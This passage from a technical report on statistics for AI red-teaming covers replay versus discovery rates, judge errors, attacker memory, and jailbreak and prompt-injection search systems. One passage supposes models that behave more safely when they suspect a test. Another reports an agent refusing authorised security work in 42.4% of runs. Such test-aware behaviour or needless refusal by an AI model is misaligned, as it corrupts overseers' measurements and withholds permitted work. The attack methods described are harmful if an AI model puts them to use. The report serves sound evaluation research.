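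|---|---|---|
| Discovery rate per run | 60% | 10% |
| Replay rate of the saved prompt | 5% | 95% |
| Chance that 20 replays include a success | 64% | Almost 100% |
| Failed replays needed to suggest a repair worked | 59 | 1 |
| Runs without a discovery needed to suggest a repair worked | 4 | 29 |

The last two rows give the smallest number of attempts for which the chance that all of them find nothing would be at most 5% if nothing had changed.

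For ordinary users, A may be the bigger problem. If many different prompts can trigger it and 10,000 people send one of them, about 500 will get the unsafe reply. This assumes that users write prompts like the attacker's, which they may not. Few people would encounter B unless its trigger is common. For example, if a company builds the trigger phrase into its product, nearly all of that product's users would be affected.

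An attacker can get A by asking repeatedly, as long as the provider doesn't notice and failed attempts have no consequences. Retrying is less useful against an agent that handles payments, for example, where a failed attempt might raise an alarm. B's low discovery rate offers little protection once one person has found the prompt, because they can publish it and it will work for almost everyone.

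Confusing the two rates does the most damage when developers try to repair the model. A developer who receives a report of A and tries the prompt once will probably see a safe reply and may dismiss the report. If the developer changes the model and tries the prompt once more, A will appear fixed 95% of the time even if the change did nothing. Rerunning the whole search is a better check, because four runs without A would be fairly good evidence that the change worked. For B, replaying the prompt once is informative, but it shows only that this prompt has stopped working. The developer would need 29 new runs of the search without B to get similar evidence that it can't find another way to produce B.

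Behaviour A ranks above behaviour B by discovery rate but below it by replay rate, so a report that gives only one of these rates can mislead readers about which behaviour to fix first.

Randomness in the model's responses also makes the search less efficient. When a fuzzer keeps an input because it reached new code, that input will normally reach the same code again, so the fuzzer can build on it. An attacker that tries each prompt once will discard a prompt with a 30% replay rate seven times out of ten. It may also spend the rest of the run refining a much less reliable prompt that happened to work once.

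### Measured replay rates

Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, measured replay rates for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. They looked for harmless requests that lead such agents to do damage. An attacker model slightly reworded an ordinary task, watched what the agent did and tried again, up to ten times. In one case the reworded task was to clean up untracked files in a project before uploading it. None of the project's files had been saved to its version history yet, so they all counted as untracked, and the agent deleted everything.

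Jones and colleagues took 152 reworded instructions that had led one agent, Claude 4.5 Haiku, to cause harm, and ran each one five more times. The agent caused harm in 57.6% of these trials, and 87.5% of the instructions led to harm at least once more.

The replay rate clearly differed between instructions. If it had been 57.6% for all of them, only about two of the 152 would have caused no harm in five attempts, but 19 caused none. Some of those 19 may have been false alarms, since human reviewers rejected nearly a quarter of the positive verdicts they sampled from the automatic judge on this agent. The 152 instructions also came from only eight tasks, so they are weaker evidence about agents in general than instructions from 152 different tasks would be.

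Jones and colleagues call an instruction reproducible if it leads to harm at least once in five attempts. This test is easy to pass, since even Behaviour A's prompt, with its 5% replay rate, would pass it 23% of the time. The 57.6% figure is more useful, and the number of harmful trials for each instruction would be more useful still. Like Park and Yun, Jones and colleagues left the original success out of the count.

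They also ran each original task five times and, for Haiku's main results, kept only the tasks in which the agent had done no harm. Without this comparison, a tester could blame the new wording for something the agent sometimes does anyway.

The study has no discovery rates to accompany these figures. Each attacker model searched only once from each starting instruction, so nobody knows how often a second search would have found the same harm. Park and Yun's experiment has discovery rates but no figures like these, which matters less because their target is a program.

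Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, kept the prompt fixed and sampled many replies to it. If each reply has a small chance ρ of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe reply among N is 1 − (1 − ρ)<sup>N</sup>. With ρ at 1%, that chance is 47% for 64 replies and 95% for 300. They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with 100 harmful requests from each of four collections. The share of requests that got at least one unsafe reply rose steadily with the number of replies, and also rose when they changed the sampling settings to make unlikely tokens more likely.

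Newer and larger models may well have a much lower ρ, but the formula still applies. Repeating an identical input is usually a waste of time with a program, but with a model it is a way of searching. It can also inflate a reported success rate if the report doesn't state the number of attempts.

### Program crashes don't always come back

The contrast with programs is less sharp than it looks in the table of three cases. In *Does Programming Language Matter?*, Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2026) examined 61,444 bugs from 559 projects in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software. OSS-Fuzz labels each crash as reproducible or unreproducible. Shirai and colleagues calculated the reproducible share for each project, then took the median for each programming language.

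| Main language | Median share of crashes labelled reproducible |
|---|---|
| Go | About 50% |
| C, Java, Python | About 85% |
| C++ | About 90% |
| Rust | 98.8% |

A crash can occur in some runs but not others because of a race condition, in which the result depends on which of two simultaneous operations finishes first. Another cause is uninitialised memory, where a program reads whatever an earlier operation left behind. The share of crashes that were reproducible also varied a lot between projects in the same language, and was only about 10% in some C++ projects.

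Shirai and colleagues cite earlier research that found 13% of OSS-Fuzz reports were unreproducible. The remaining 87% is close to the 87.5% for computer-use agents, but the two figures are based on different definitions of reproducible. In OSS-Fuzz, the unreproducible crashes are the ones that occur intermittently, whereas Jones and colleagues count an instruction as reproducible even if it led to harm in only one attempt out of five. The agents' figure would be lower under a stricter standard.

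A yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish a crash that returns half the time from one that returns once in a thousand attempts. A replay rate would therefore be useful for intermittent crashes too, particularly in Go. Developers are also less likely to fix unreproducible bugs, according to the same earlier research. But a programmer can often trace an intermittent crash to a specific cause and remove it, while random replies are part of how people normally use a language model.

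### Why replies vary at temperature zero

Temperature controls how often the target's software picks less likely tokens. In practice, the replies still vary when a tester sets it to zero, even though the software then always picks the most likely token.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) explains why a language model's reply can depend on how busy the server is. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, a computer may calculate (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> as 0, but 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) as 0.1. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the number of requests in the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers.

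Thinking Machines Lab sent a large Qwen model the same request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After the lab rewrote the low-level routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 replies were identical.

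Replies can also differ depending on whether the server reused stored work from an earlier request. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes this happening in tests that sent requests one at a time, so batch size could not vary.

People who run a model themselves can make it repeat its replies exactly, but this slows it down. In a speed test by Thinking Machines Lab, a batch of requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of about 34%. SGLang also accepts a random seed with each request, so a reply can repeat exactly even above temperature zero. *LLM-42* (2026) notes that such methods are still used mostly for debugging and verification, probably because of the slowdown. Someone testing a hosted model therefore usually has to accept some variation.

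This numerical noise probably explains only a small part of a low replay rate, since most of the variation at ordinary temperatures comes from the random draw. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the noise's effect on token probabilities was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. The noise is therefore unlikely to make a model comply when it is almost certain to refuse, though it might change the outcome in a borderline case.

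The replay rate should be measured at the settings users get, including random sampling. If a prompt produces an unsafe reply 5% of the time at the usual temperature, it will often produce none at temperature zero, because the most likely reply is a safe one. The tester would then record a replay rate of zero, even though one in twenty users who sent the prompt would see the failure. A saved prompt and seed are still very useful for studying a failure.

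### No agreed measure of coverage

Code coverage gives a fuzzer's operator some idea of how much code remains untested, though it doesn't prove that the tested code has no bugs. When Fuzzilli found no bugs in V8 after 72 hours, it had covered only 17.85% of the code, so the result was weak evidence that V8 was free of bugs.

AI agents make coverage harder to define even when the target is a program, because they search by reasoning about the code as well as running it. Park and Yun call AFuzz's record of tested ideas "scenario coverage". Each entry pairs a place in the code with an idea about what might be wrong there. A new idea counts as a repeat if its place in the code is within 20 lines of an earlier idea's and a small language model classifies the two ideas as the same. The record can't show what share of the possible ideas AFuzz has tried, because nobody has a complete list.

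Researchers don't agree on what coverage should measure for language models. Testers of small neural networks have used the share of artificial neurons that a set of inputs activates. *RACC* (2026) argues that this measure doesn't suit safety testing of large language models, because it doesn't scale and was designed for other purposes. It proposes six measures based on how a model internally represents safety-related concepts, alone and in combination. Calculating them requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders testing a hosted model generally lack.

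*Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) measures coverage by how many categories of a safety policy, and optionally how many languages, yield failures. One setting has 14 categories and eight languages. The paper acknowledges that a high score can mean either that the search is good or that the target is unsafe. A perfectly safe model would score zero however thoroughly someone had tested it. Code coverage, by contrast, doesn't depend on finding failures, since a fuzzer can execute every line of a program and find no bugs.

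Fuzzing uses coverage mainly to measure how much of a program the tests have explored. A count of failures doesn't measure how much of a language model the search has explored, so it can't serve the same purpose. Until a better measure is available, testers can at least list the topics, languages and types of attack they tried, including those that produced no failures.

### Failures without clear boundaries

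A discovery rate also requires a list of separate things to find. Noumi and colleagues define a target as having a finite set of real weaknesses and measure a search by the share it finds. This definition suits a program fairly well. Klees and colleagues could sort tens of thousands of crashes into nine bugs because each bug went away with a particular fix.

A model's unsafe behaviours have no such natural units. Jones and colleagues' judge gave each attempt a harm score from 0 to 100 and generally counted 50 or more as a success, so a small change in the threshold would have changed the number of successes. When they sorted 437 successful instructions for Haiku by the weakness each exploited, they got 99 categories, which they merged into 29 clusters.

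Both numbers are valid, but they would give different discovery rates. Suppose a cluster contains five categories, and each run has a 20% chance of finding each one independently. The discovery rate is 20% for each category and 67% for the cluster. Two teams could run identical searches and publish very different rates because one used broader groups.

### Repairs and unannounced changes

A software patch usually changes a few lines, and the developer can see which ones. A patch to an image decoder is unlikely to affect a bug in the network code, so most old discovery rates remain roughly valid. Patches can still introduce new bugs, and earlier work cited by Shirai and colleagues found that recent code changes had introduced about 77% of the OSS-Fuzz bugs it studied.

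Developers often repair a model by retraining it on examples of the failure. Retraining changes numbers that the model uses for many different replies, so it can raise or lower the rates of behaviours that nobody was trying to change. It may also leave much of the original problem. Hajra and colleagues collected unsafe replies by three sampling methods and retrained a model on each collection. They then measured the attack success rate, here the share of harmful requests for which sampling turned up an unsafe reply. It was still 24% after retraining on the most varied collection, and 36% and 41% after retraining on the other two. An overall rate doesn't show which individual behaviours became rarer, so a tester would have to measure both rates again for each important finding.

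Hosted models can also change without anyone telling the tester, as Park and Yun feared. Results can shift even if the model stays the same. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the software running the model was different. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a random seed normally can't hold a hosted model's version or serving conditions constant.

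A replay rate can therefore go out of date, unlike a crash on a saved copy of a program. If a prompt worked in eight of ten attempts in March and three of ten in June, the cause could be a fix, a change on the server or luck. Testers can spot such changes more easily by sending the same set of prompts at the start and end of every experiment.

Replay rates also don't transfer reliably from one model to another. Jones and colleagues took 117 instructions that had caused harm with Claude 4.5 Haiku or Opus and ran them three times on each of seven other agents. Depending on the agent, between 35.0% and 53.8% of the instructions caused harm at least once.

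### Models that suspect a test

Programs can also behave differently under test. Developers often fuzz a "debug" build, which has extra internal checks that the public version lacks. In V8, one of these checks would catch the overflowing 16-bit count that AFuzz found. Testers know about this difference and can easily manage it by running both versions, as AFuzz does.

A language model's reply depends on everything in its input, including any hints that the situation is artificial. If a model has learned to behave more carefully when a conversation looks like a test, the tester has no switch to turn that off. Suppose behaviour A would appear in 60% of runs if the model treated them all as real use, but it treats 80% of them as tests and behaves safely in those. The measured discovery rate would be 12%.

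More runs would not correct this bias, because it is in the same direction every time. The replay rate has the same bias if the replays also look like tests.

More realistic tests should help. Jones and colleagues required every reworded instruction to pass a check that it sounded like something a real user would ask, and they used tasks involving ordinary desktop programs. *Jailbreak-Zero* also measures how closely its prompts resemble normal user inputs. However, the model being tested might still notice clues that people and other models miss.

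### What carries over from fuzzing

When an AI agent searches a program, fuzzing's reporting practice needs hardly any change. The agent adds new settings to record, but a table like Park and Yun's means the same as one for a conventional fuzzer.

Much of that practice also suits searches of a model. Runs should still start fresh, the configuration should stay fixed, and the results should show how many runs found each behaviour. The second number becomes necessary wherever fuzzing relies on a saved input doing the same thing twice, mainly in describing a finding and in checking a repair. For the two invented behaviours, a report might look like this:

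| Behaviour | Runs that found it | Successful replays of one saved prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 20 | 5 of 100 |
| B | 2 of 20 | 95 of 100 |

The report should also give the dates, the model version and the temperature of the replays. Twelve runs that find A will probably save twelve different prompts, and the replay rate of one is little guide to the rates of the others. Replaying each prompt 100 times would take 1,200 requests, which is cheap for a chatbot but could cost more than the search did for a computer-use agent. In that case, a tester might replay each prompt only five or ten times and publish the separate counts.

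## Defining the run, the configuration and the budget

Readers learn little from "12 of 20 runs found it" unless they know what a run was. The first step is to write down what the tester repeated, what stayed the same each time, and the budget for each run. Starting each run fresh is fairly easy in fuzzing, because a fuzzer keeps what it has learned in a folder that the tester can empty. It takes more care with red-teaming systems, which increasingly learn from their own past attacks and store the lessons in several places.

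### One linked search is one trial

By the reasoning in Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), an attacker model that sends a chatbot 100 prompts, using each reply to write the next prompt, has completed one trial, because each prompt depends on the ones before it. A second trial has to be a fresh run, with a different random seed or a different person running it. Counting the prompts as separate trials would make the sample look 100 times larger than it is. Kaur considers this the most likely way for evaluators to misuse such statistics in their own favour.

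The share of prompts that get an unsafe reply can be very different from the share of runs that get at least one. In an invented example, a tester does ten runs of 100 prompts each. In one run, the attacker happens to find a trick at prompt 45 and keeps using it, which produces 50 unsafe replies. The other nine runs produce none. Over all 1,000 prompts, 5% led to an unsafe reply. If each prompt had an independent 5% chance, 99.4% of runs would get at least one unsafe reply, but only one run in ten did.

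When the prompts come from a fixed list and don't depend on earlier replies, each prompt can reasonably count as a trial, but the report still has to state whether it is counting prompts or replies. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an older model. Anthropic tested 328 prompts, sampled five replies to each, and reported four cases (1.2% of prompts) in which a reply was more harmful than a standard refusal. If one bad reply was enough to count a prompt, the published numbers are consistent with anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2% of replies being bad.

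Linked prompts are awkward to count but often worth using, because the attacker can learn from its failures. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) compared linked and independent attempts at OpenAI. An attacker model tried to make a GPT-5-series model break instructions that should have taken priority, either with independent attempts or with access to the results of its earlier ones. With the same number of queries, the linked search succeeded on a larger share of the test cases, especially when the number of queries was large.

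A tester who has made 50 independent attempts can work out what five would typically have found. This doesn't work for a linked search, because each attempt depends on the ones before it. To learn how much a linked search's results vary, the tester has to repeat the whole search.

### When runs share a memory

PIMiner, a system that Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Against Agent*, describe, shows how many things a tester may need to reset. It searches for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page, file or tool result that an AI agent reads while doing something else. Each test case pairs an ordinary task with a harmful action that the attacker wants the agent to take. PIMiner typically gets about ten attempts per case, and it has three kinds of memory:

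- **Within a case**, it keeps every earlier prompt, the agent's response, the verdict, and its own analysis of what went wrong.
- **Between cases in the same test set**, it keeps a summary of what has worked so far against this target.
- **Between test sets and targets**, it keeps a library of strategies, each in its own file with examples, the targets it suits and the conditions under which it fails.

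After each test set, another agent updates the library. When an attack succeeds, the agent can add an example to a strategy, widen the strategy's scope or create a new file. When a strategy fails repeatedly, the agent narrows its scope, so PIMiner also learns from test sets on which every attack failed.

This makes PIMiner a better attacker, but even the cases within one test are then not independent. On one benchmark, PIMiner succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 16 of 21 cases (76.2%). A lucky discovery on the third case could have helped with many of the remaining 18. PIMiner also works on several cases at once, so the advice available for a case may depend on which others finished first. The success rate could therefore vary more between passes over the same 21 cases than it would if the cases were independent.

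The problem is worse if the library keeps growing from run to run. Suppose a fresh search has a 10% chance of finding some behaviour, but later runs find it 90% of the time once the winning strategy is in the library. On average, ten runs with a shared library would find the behaviour 3.8 times, whereas ten fresh runs would find it once. The results would also be erratic, because in about a third of such experiments no run would find it. Neither outcome is a good guide to what someone starting from scratch should expect.

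There are two sound ways to repeat PIMiner. A tester can start each run with an empty library and repeat all of the training, which measures how reliably the whole method works. Or the tester can save one finished library, restore that copy before every run and clear the other two memories. This takes much less computation, but the resulting rates apply only to that library, and another round of training might produce different strategies. The resets are fairly simple because PIMiner's agents run in separate sessions and the surrounding program passes information between them through files.

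In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested AHA, a system that searches for weaknesses in coding agents such as Claude Code. AHA's memory is a graph of "vulnerability concepts", or explanations of why certain attacks work, which it builds during a discovery phase. Mao and colleagues then froze the graph and allowed one attack on each new test case, with no retries or feedback, so success on one case could not help with the next. To measure how often AHA discovers each concept, a tester would have to repeat the discovery phase, starting from an empty graph each time.

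An attacker's weights can also store what it has learned from earlier attacks. OpenAI trained GPT-Red by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for successful attacks on a group of models that were learning to resist them. After training ends, the weights are a fixed part of the configuration, like a saved library. If training continues between runs, the attacker in later runs has learned from its earlier successes. Wallace and colleagues also used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 to resist attacks. A low success rate for GPT-Red against GPT-5.6 could therefore partly reflect the target's training against this particular attacker, and researchers should report when the attacker and target have trained together.

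Testers can make runs dependent on each other by reading the results of one and improving the attacker's instructions before the next. The target also needs resetting if it is an agent that can change files or accounts. AHA starts a new container (an isolated copy of the working environment) for every attack, and *Patch-to-PoC* restarted the virtual machine from a saved snapshot in its Linux kernel experiments.

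### What a configuration should record

| Part | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Model and version, effort setting, instructions, tools, agent software, and any memory or training it starts with |
| Target | Model version, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), temperature and other sampling settings, tools, dates of testing |
| Judge | Model or rule, exact instructions, threshold for "unsafe" |
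| Starting inputs | Attack goals, example prompts, and the order in which the search uses them |
| Stopping rule | First success, a fixed number of attempts, or a decision by a person or model |
| Budget per run | Queries to the target, tokens, money and time |

A description of the configuration should name the attacker model first, because it can account for a large part of a result. In the main comparison by Mao and colleagues, AHA ran on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, while the rival methods generated their discovery attacks with Qwen-3.7-Max. On the AgentHazard benchmark, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the model under attack in Claude Code, AHA succeeded in 85.6% of cases and the best rival in 70.0%. When Mao and colleagues repeated the test with AHA on Qwen-3.7-Max, it scored 70.0%, the same as the best rival.

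AHA kept its lead on the AgentDyn benchmark, with 34% against 23%. On a third benchmark, DTap, it led the rivals in this fairer test by only one case out of 98. The test left out a method called AutoRISE, which could not be matched in the same way because its researcher runs on the host model. AutoRISE had scored three cases higher on DTap than AHA's new result. So part of AHA's original advantage came from its design and part from a different attacker model.

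The version of the software around the model can change during an experiment. In *MobileCybench*, a benchmark in which AI agents look for vulnerabilities in Android apps, 30 of the 100 runs with Claude Opus 4.8 used one version of Claude Code and 70 used a later one (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The agent succeeded in 30% of the runs with the older version and 20% of those with the newer one. Chance could easily explain a difference of that size, but if the paper hadn't given the version numbers, readers couldn't consider whether the software change caused it. The logs don't identify the exact model behind each provider's service, a limitation that most testers of hosted models will share.

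The same paper shows why testers should check that a written limit is enforced. Some runs had a nominal limit of 30 turns, but the agents' own software did not enforce it, and the real limit was two hours per run. Of the 62 such runs that recorded a turn count, 60 went past 30 turns.

The results should also include the attacker's refusals. Claude Opus 5 refused to continue in 42.4% of its *MobileCybench* runs, even though the researchers had Anthropic's special authorisation for security work. Across all five agents, 38 runs ended without an exploit and ten ran out of time. Zhang and colleagues counted these as failures instead of dropping them. This is the right choice for a discovery rate, because anyone who uses the same agent will meet the same refusals. A tester should decide before the experiment which technical faults justify a replacement run.

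Identifying the judge requires its instructions as well as a model name such as "GPT-5.5", because small changes to the instructions can change its verdicts. AHA stores a hash of its judge's instructions (a short code that changes if anyone edits the text) and won't run if the hash no longer matches.

The stopping rule affects which behaviours a run can find. If a run stops at the first unsafe reply, an easy behaviour can end it before the attacker reaches a harder one, which lowers the harder one's discovery rate. Some stopping rules also make the length of a run less predictable. AHA's discovery phase ends when a monitoring agent sends a stop signal or the search reaches its limit, and its 18 discovery phases used between 28 and 100 queries. A configuration can include such a rule, but the report should then give the length of every run.

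A budget needs to be stated in more than one unit, because runs with the same limit in one unit can differ greatly in another. In *Patch-to-PoC*, GPT-5.1 Codex Max at its highest effort cost an average of $4.02 per bug and took 19 minutes. Despite the lower effort setting, GPT-5.1 Codex at medium effort cost $4.66 and took 34 minutes, partly because its failed attempts took a long time. Both had a ten-hour limit and no spending limit. The time limit hardly mattered, because every success at the highest effort came within 34 minutes.

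Equal numbers of queries can also require different amounts of computation. An attacker that keeps a long history has to process it again at each attempt, which is why Wang and colleagues give PIMiner only the most relevant strategies and a short summary of its recent experience. Preparation also uses queries and computation, and is easy to leave out of the budget. PIMiner first trained on eight combinations of test set and target with 20 cases each, which could take up to 1,600 queries at ten attempts per case. Training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs. A company that will reuse an attacker for years may reasonably spread this computation over many tests, as long as it says so.

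### The best of 392 replies against a single reply

Even with a carefully recorded budget, two scores aren't comparable if they count success differently. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found an example in a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Huang and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for GCG, an established method, both against the Llama 2 13B chat model. Each rate was the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer.

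GCG takes 500 steps to refine a string of characters to add to a request. Huang and colleagues sampled one reply to the final version and judged it. Their own method kept the request fixed and varied the target's sampling settings. It sampled eight replies at each of 49 settings, or 392 replies per request. A scoring model picked the most promising reply, and the judge assessed only that one.

Under the formula for repeated sampling that Hajra and colleagues used, 1 − (1 − p)<sup>K</sup>, a request that gets an unsafe reply only one time in 100 (p = 0.01) has a 0.98 chance of at least one success in 392 tries (K = 392). A score of 0.89 would require a p of only about 0.006 if all requests were equally hard and the scoring model always picked out an unsafe reply when there was one. Real requests vary in difficulty, so this is not an estimate of the method's true single-reply rate, but it shows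 that 0.89 and 0.31 can't be compared directly. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would give GCG credit if any of 392 strings from its 500 steps worked.

They also checked whether the sampling settings mattered as much as Huang and colleagues had thought. Using Llama 2 chat models, they sampled 49 replies to each of 100 harmful requests at every setting. The success rate for a single reply stayed around 0.2 at most settings and changed noticeably only at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature.

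This can happen because a higher temperature spreads the successes over more requests. Here is a simplified, invented case with 100 requests:

| | Low temperature | High temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 20 easy requests | Succeed every time | Succeed 80% of the time |
| 80 hard requests | Never succeed | Succeed 5% of the time |
| Success rate for one reply | 20% | 20% |
| Requests with a success in 49 replies | 20% | 94% |

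A tester who sampled one reply per request would see no effect of temperature, while one who sampled 49 would see a very large effect. Both measurements would be correct, because the result depends on the number of attempts as well as the temperature.

Repeatedly sending an unmodified request can work better than most elaborate jailbreaks. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, giving each about 50 attempts per request, with a baseline that sent the unmodified request once. Chouldechova and colleagues later sent each of the same 160 requests, unmodified, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as unsafe. In the earlier evaluation, the best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on that model, and most had scored below 60%.

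The comparison is inexact because the two teams used different judges. Some of the requests were quite innocent, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, which makes a high score easier for any method. Only someone who controls the sampling settings can use a temperature of 2.0. But the result is strong enough to put the burden of proof on advocates of more complicated methods. Anyone who reports the best of 50 attempts should also report what 50 plain repetitions achieve with the same target, settings and judge.

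Papers can use the same name for different scores. Chouldechova and colleagues found that "Top-1" in one paper meant the share of requests on which at least one of several attacks worked, while in another it meant the success rate of the best single attack over all requests. If two attacks each work on a different half of the requests, the score is 100% by the first definition and 50% by the second.

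### What two attempts can hide

The number of attempts matters just as much when each attempt is a complete run. Zhang and colleagues ran every *MobileCybench* configuration twice. A configuration here is one agent attacking one app from a given position, with or without the app's source code. After each run, hidden checks tested whether the agent's exploit had broken one of the app's security rules, such as the rule that only the Home Assistant app may report the phone's location. The headline score is pass@2, which counts a configuration as a success if at least one of its two runs succeeds.

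The two runs of *Patch-to-PoC* at the highest effort, which reproduced 56% and 52% of the kernel bugs, allow the same calculation:

| | *MobileCybench*, 250 configurations | *Patch-to-PoC*, 100 bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Success in at least one run | 77 (30.8%) | 63 (63%) |
| Success in both runs | 47 (18.8%) | 45 (45%) |
| Success in only one run | 30 (12.0%) | 18 (18%) |
| Average success rate of one run | 24.8% | 54% |

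In *MobileCybench*, 39% of the successes counted by pass@2 appeared in only one of the two runs. This share differed greatly between apps. Of the 20 configurations that succeeded for the reading app wallabag, 19 did so in both runs, compared with only one of eight for Nextcloud Talk. Pass@2 counts all of these successes equally, although someone repeating the Nextcloud Talk tests once should expect many of that app's successes not to recur.

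The choice of metric can change the order of the agents. GPT-5.6 Sol comes first on pass@2, with 19 configurations to GPT-5.5's 18, so a leaderboard showing only pass@2 would rank it higher. But GPT-5.5 succeeded in 30 of its 100 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 29. Both gaps are far too small to show which agent is better, so it is sensible to treat the two as about equal.

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the one-run successes to ordinary variation, but they trace a minority to causes outside the agents, such as a provider's refusal or a change in network settings between attempts. Those are differences in the configuration, and without good records they would have been mistaken for ordinary variation. When both runs succeeded, they nearly always exploited the same weaknesses (42 of the 44 cases the researchers could check).

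*Patch-to-PoC* then reran only the bugs that both runs had missed. A third round reproduced one more, bringing the total to 64, and further rounds added none. This method takes fewer runs than repeating every bug to count how many the agent can reproduce at least once. It can't show how reliably the agent reproduces them, because the later rounds left out the bugs it had already reproduced.

### A rule for comparing configurations

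Two configurations being compared should have the same budget per run, the same number of runs and the same number of scored attempts at each goal. A report should give the average result of a single run next to any "at least one" score. It should also include plain repetition of the original request, at the same budget, as a baseline.

Published results often break this rule, and whether they can be corrected depends on the records kept. If one team made ten independent runs and another made five, the formula for drawing k runs from m gives the expected result of five runs for each team. For a linked search, a detailed log can show what had been found by the fiftieth query, but this is only a rough guide to a search with a limit of 50, because an attacker set up to use 500 queries may begin more slowly. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that such mismatches are often impossible to correct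 afterwards unless the team kept very detailed data, so testers should save every attempt with its verdict, time and cost.

When one search costs far more per run than another, the two can't have equal budgets and equal numbers of runs at once, so the report should compare them both ways. Park and Yun did this, and found that their four-stage pipeline did better with equal seeds but worse with equal spending. Suppose search A costs $20 per run and finds a behaviour in half of its runs, while search B costs $5 and finds it in 20%. A is better per run, but four runs of B also cost $20 and have a 59% chance of finding the behaviour at least once.

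## Confirming findings and matching them across runs

Before reporting that a failure was found in "12 of 20 runs", someone has to decide whether each run produced a genuine failure and whether it was the same one found in the other runs. In software testing, running the program usually confirms a failure, and seeing which failures a fix removes can show which are the same. With a language model, someone has to make both judgements by reading text, and mistakes can change the discovery rate a great deal.

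### How judge errors change a measured rate

A judge can miss an unsafe reply or flag a safe one. Its true-positive rate is the share of unsafe replies it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of safe replies it flags. If the true share of unsafe replies is a, the share that the judge flags will on average be

true-positive rate × a + false-positive rate × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how an apparently fair comparison can go wrong. In their example, two models each give an unsafe reply half the time, and the same judge is right about 80% of each model's replies. The error rates in this table reproduce their result:

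| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True share of unsafe replies | 50% | 50% |
| Unsafe replies the judge flags | 76% | 90% |
| Safe replies the judge flags | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected measured rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Model 2 looks considerably less safe, although the two are equally safe. Collecting more replies would only make the false difference look more certain.

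Real judges make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe responses for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models. Another paper's judge flagged replies that contained only an end-of-text marker. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each target and each attack method, which jailbreak papers rarely do. They also note that a judge's accuracy means little until someone has written down what counts as unsafe.

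### Why long searches collect false alarms

Even a judge with a 1% false-positive rate can produce false findings in most runs, because each search gives it many chances to make a mistake. Suppose a target never shows a certain behaviour, and each run looks for it with 200 candidate prompts. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that a run reports at least one failure is 1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 87%. In a set of 20 runs, about 17 would report the behaviour, making it look like one of the most reliable findings in the report.

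Real but rare failures have a similar problem. If one reply in 1,000 is unsafe, and the judge catches 90% of unsafe replies but also flags 1% of safe ones, only about one in 12 of the replies it flags will be unsafe.

The judge's errors in a real search won't be independent. If the target refuses every prompt in the same words, the judge will probably classify all 200 replies correctly. But if the attacker uses the judge's verdicts to choose its next prompt, it may elicit more of the harmless replies that the judge wrongly flags, and false alarms will then be more frequent than the formula predicts.

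### How reliable judges are under attack

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested safety judges on replies from four small and medium-sized open models. The models received 100 harmful requests, either unchanged or through one of four automated attacks. One judge screened the replies, people labelled 6,642 of those it flagged, and four other judges assessed the labelled replies. When harmful and harmless replies were equally common, these four judges were on average only slightly better than a coin flip.

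The judges' accuracy also depended on the target model. On replies to unmodified requests, one judge was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a larger Gemma model. Moving the threshold for "harmful" didn't solve the problem. Given one harmful and one harmless reply from Llama 3.1 8B, a judge called JailJudge gave the harmful one the higher score only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

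These figures cover only replies that the first judge had already flagged, which left out most of the obvious refusals. Judges may do better on unfiltered replies, but a second judge used to check the first one's flags would receive the same kind of filtered set. The four judges were also specialised open models, one built on Llama 2. A current frontier model with careful instructions may do much better, but testers should measure that before relying on it.

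The study also found that false alarms build up with repeated sampling. An attack called Best-of-N makes small random changes to a request and tries up to 10,000 versions. Against the smallest Gemma model, it had the highest raw attack success rate (here, the share of requests with at least one flagged reply) but the lowest rate after a correction for false alarms.

Having several judges vote did not reliably prevent errors, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. On some behaviours they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. When all the other judges had misjudged a reply, the remaining judge's accuracy fell from a little above 50% to between about 17% and 30%. Accuracy would not have fallen if the judges' errors had been independent.

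### Correcting the rate

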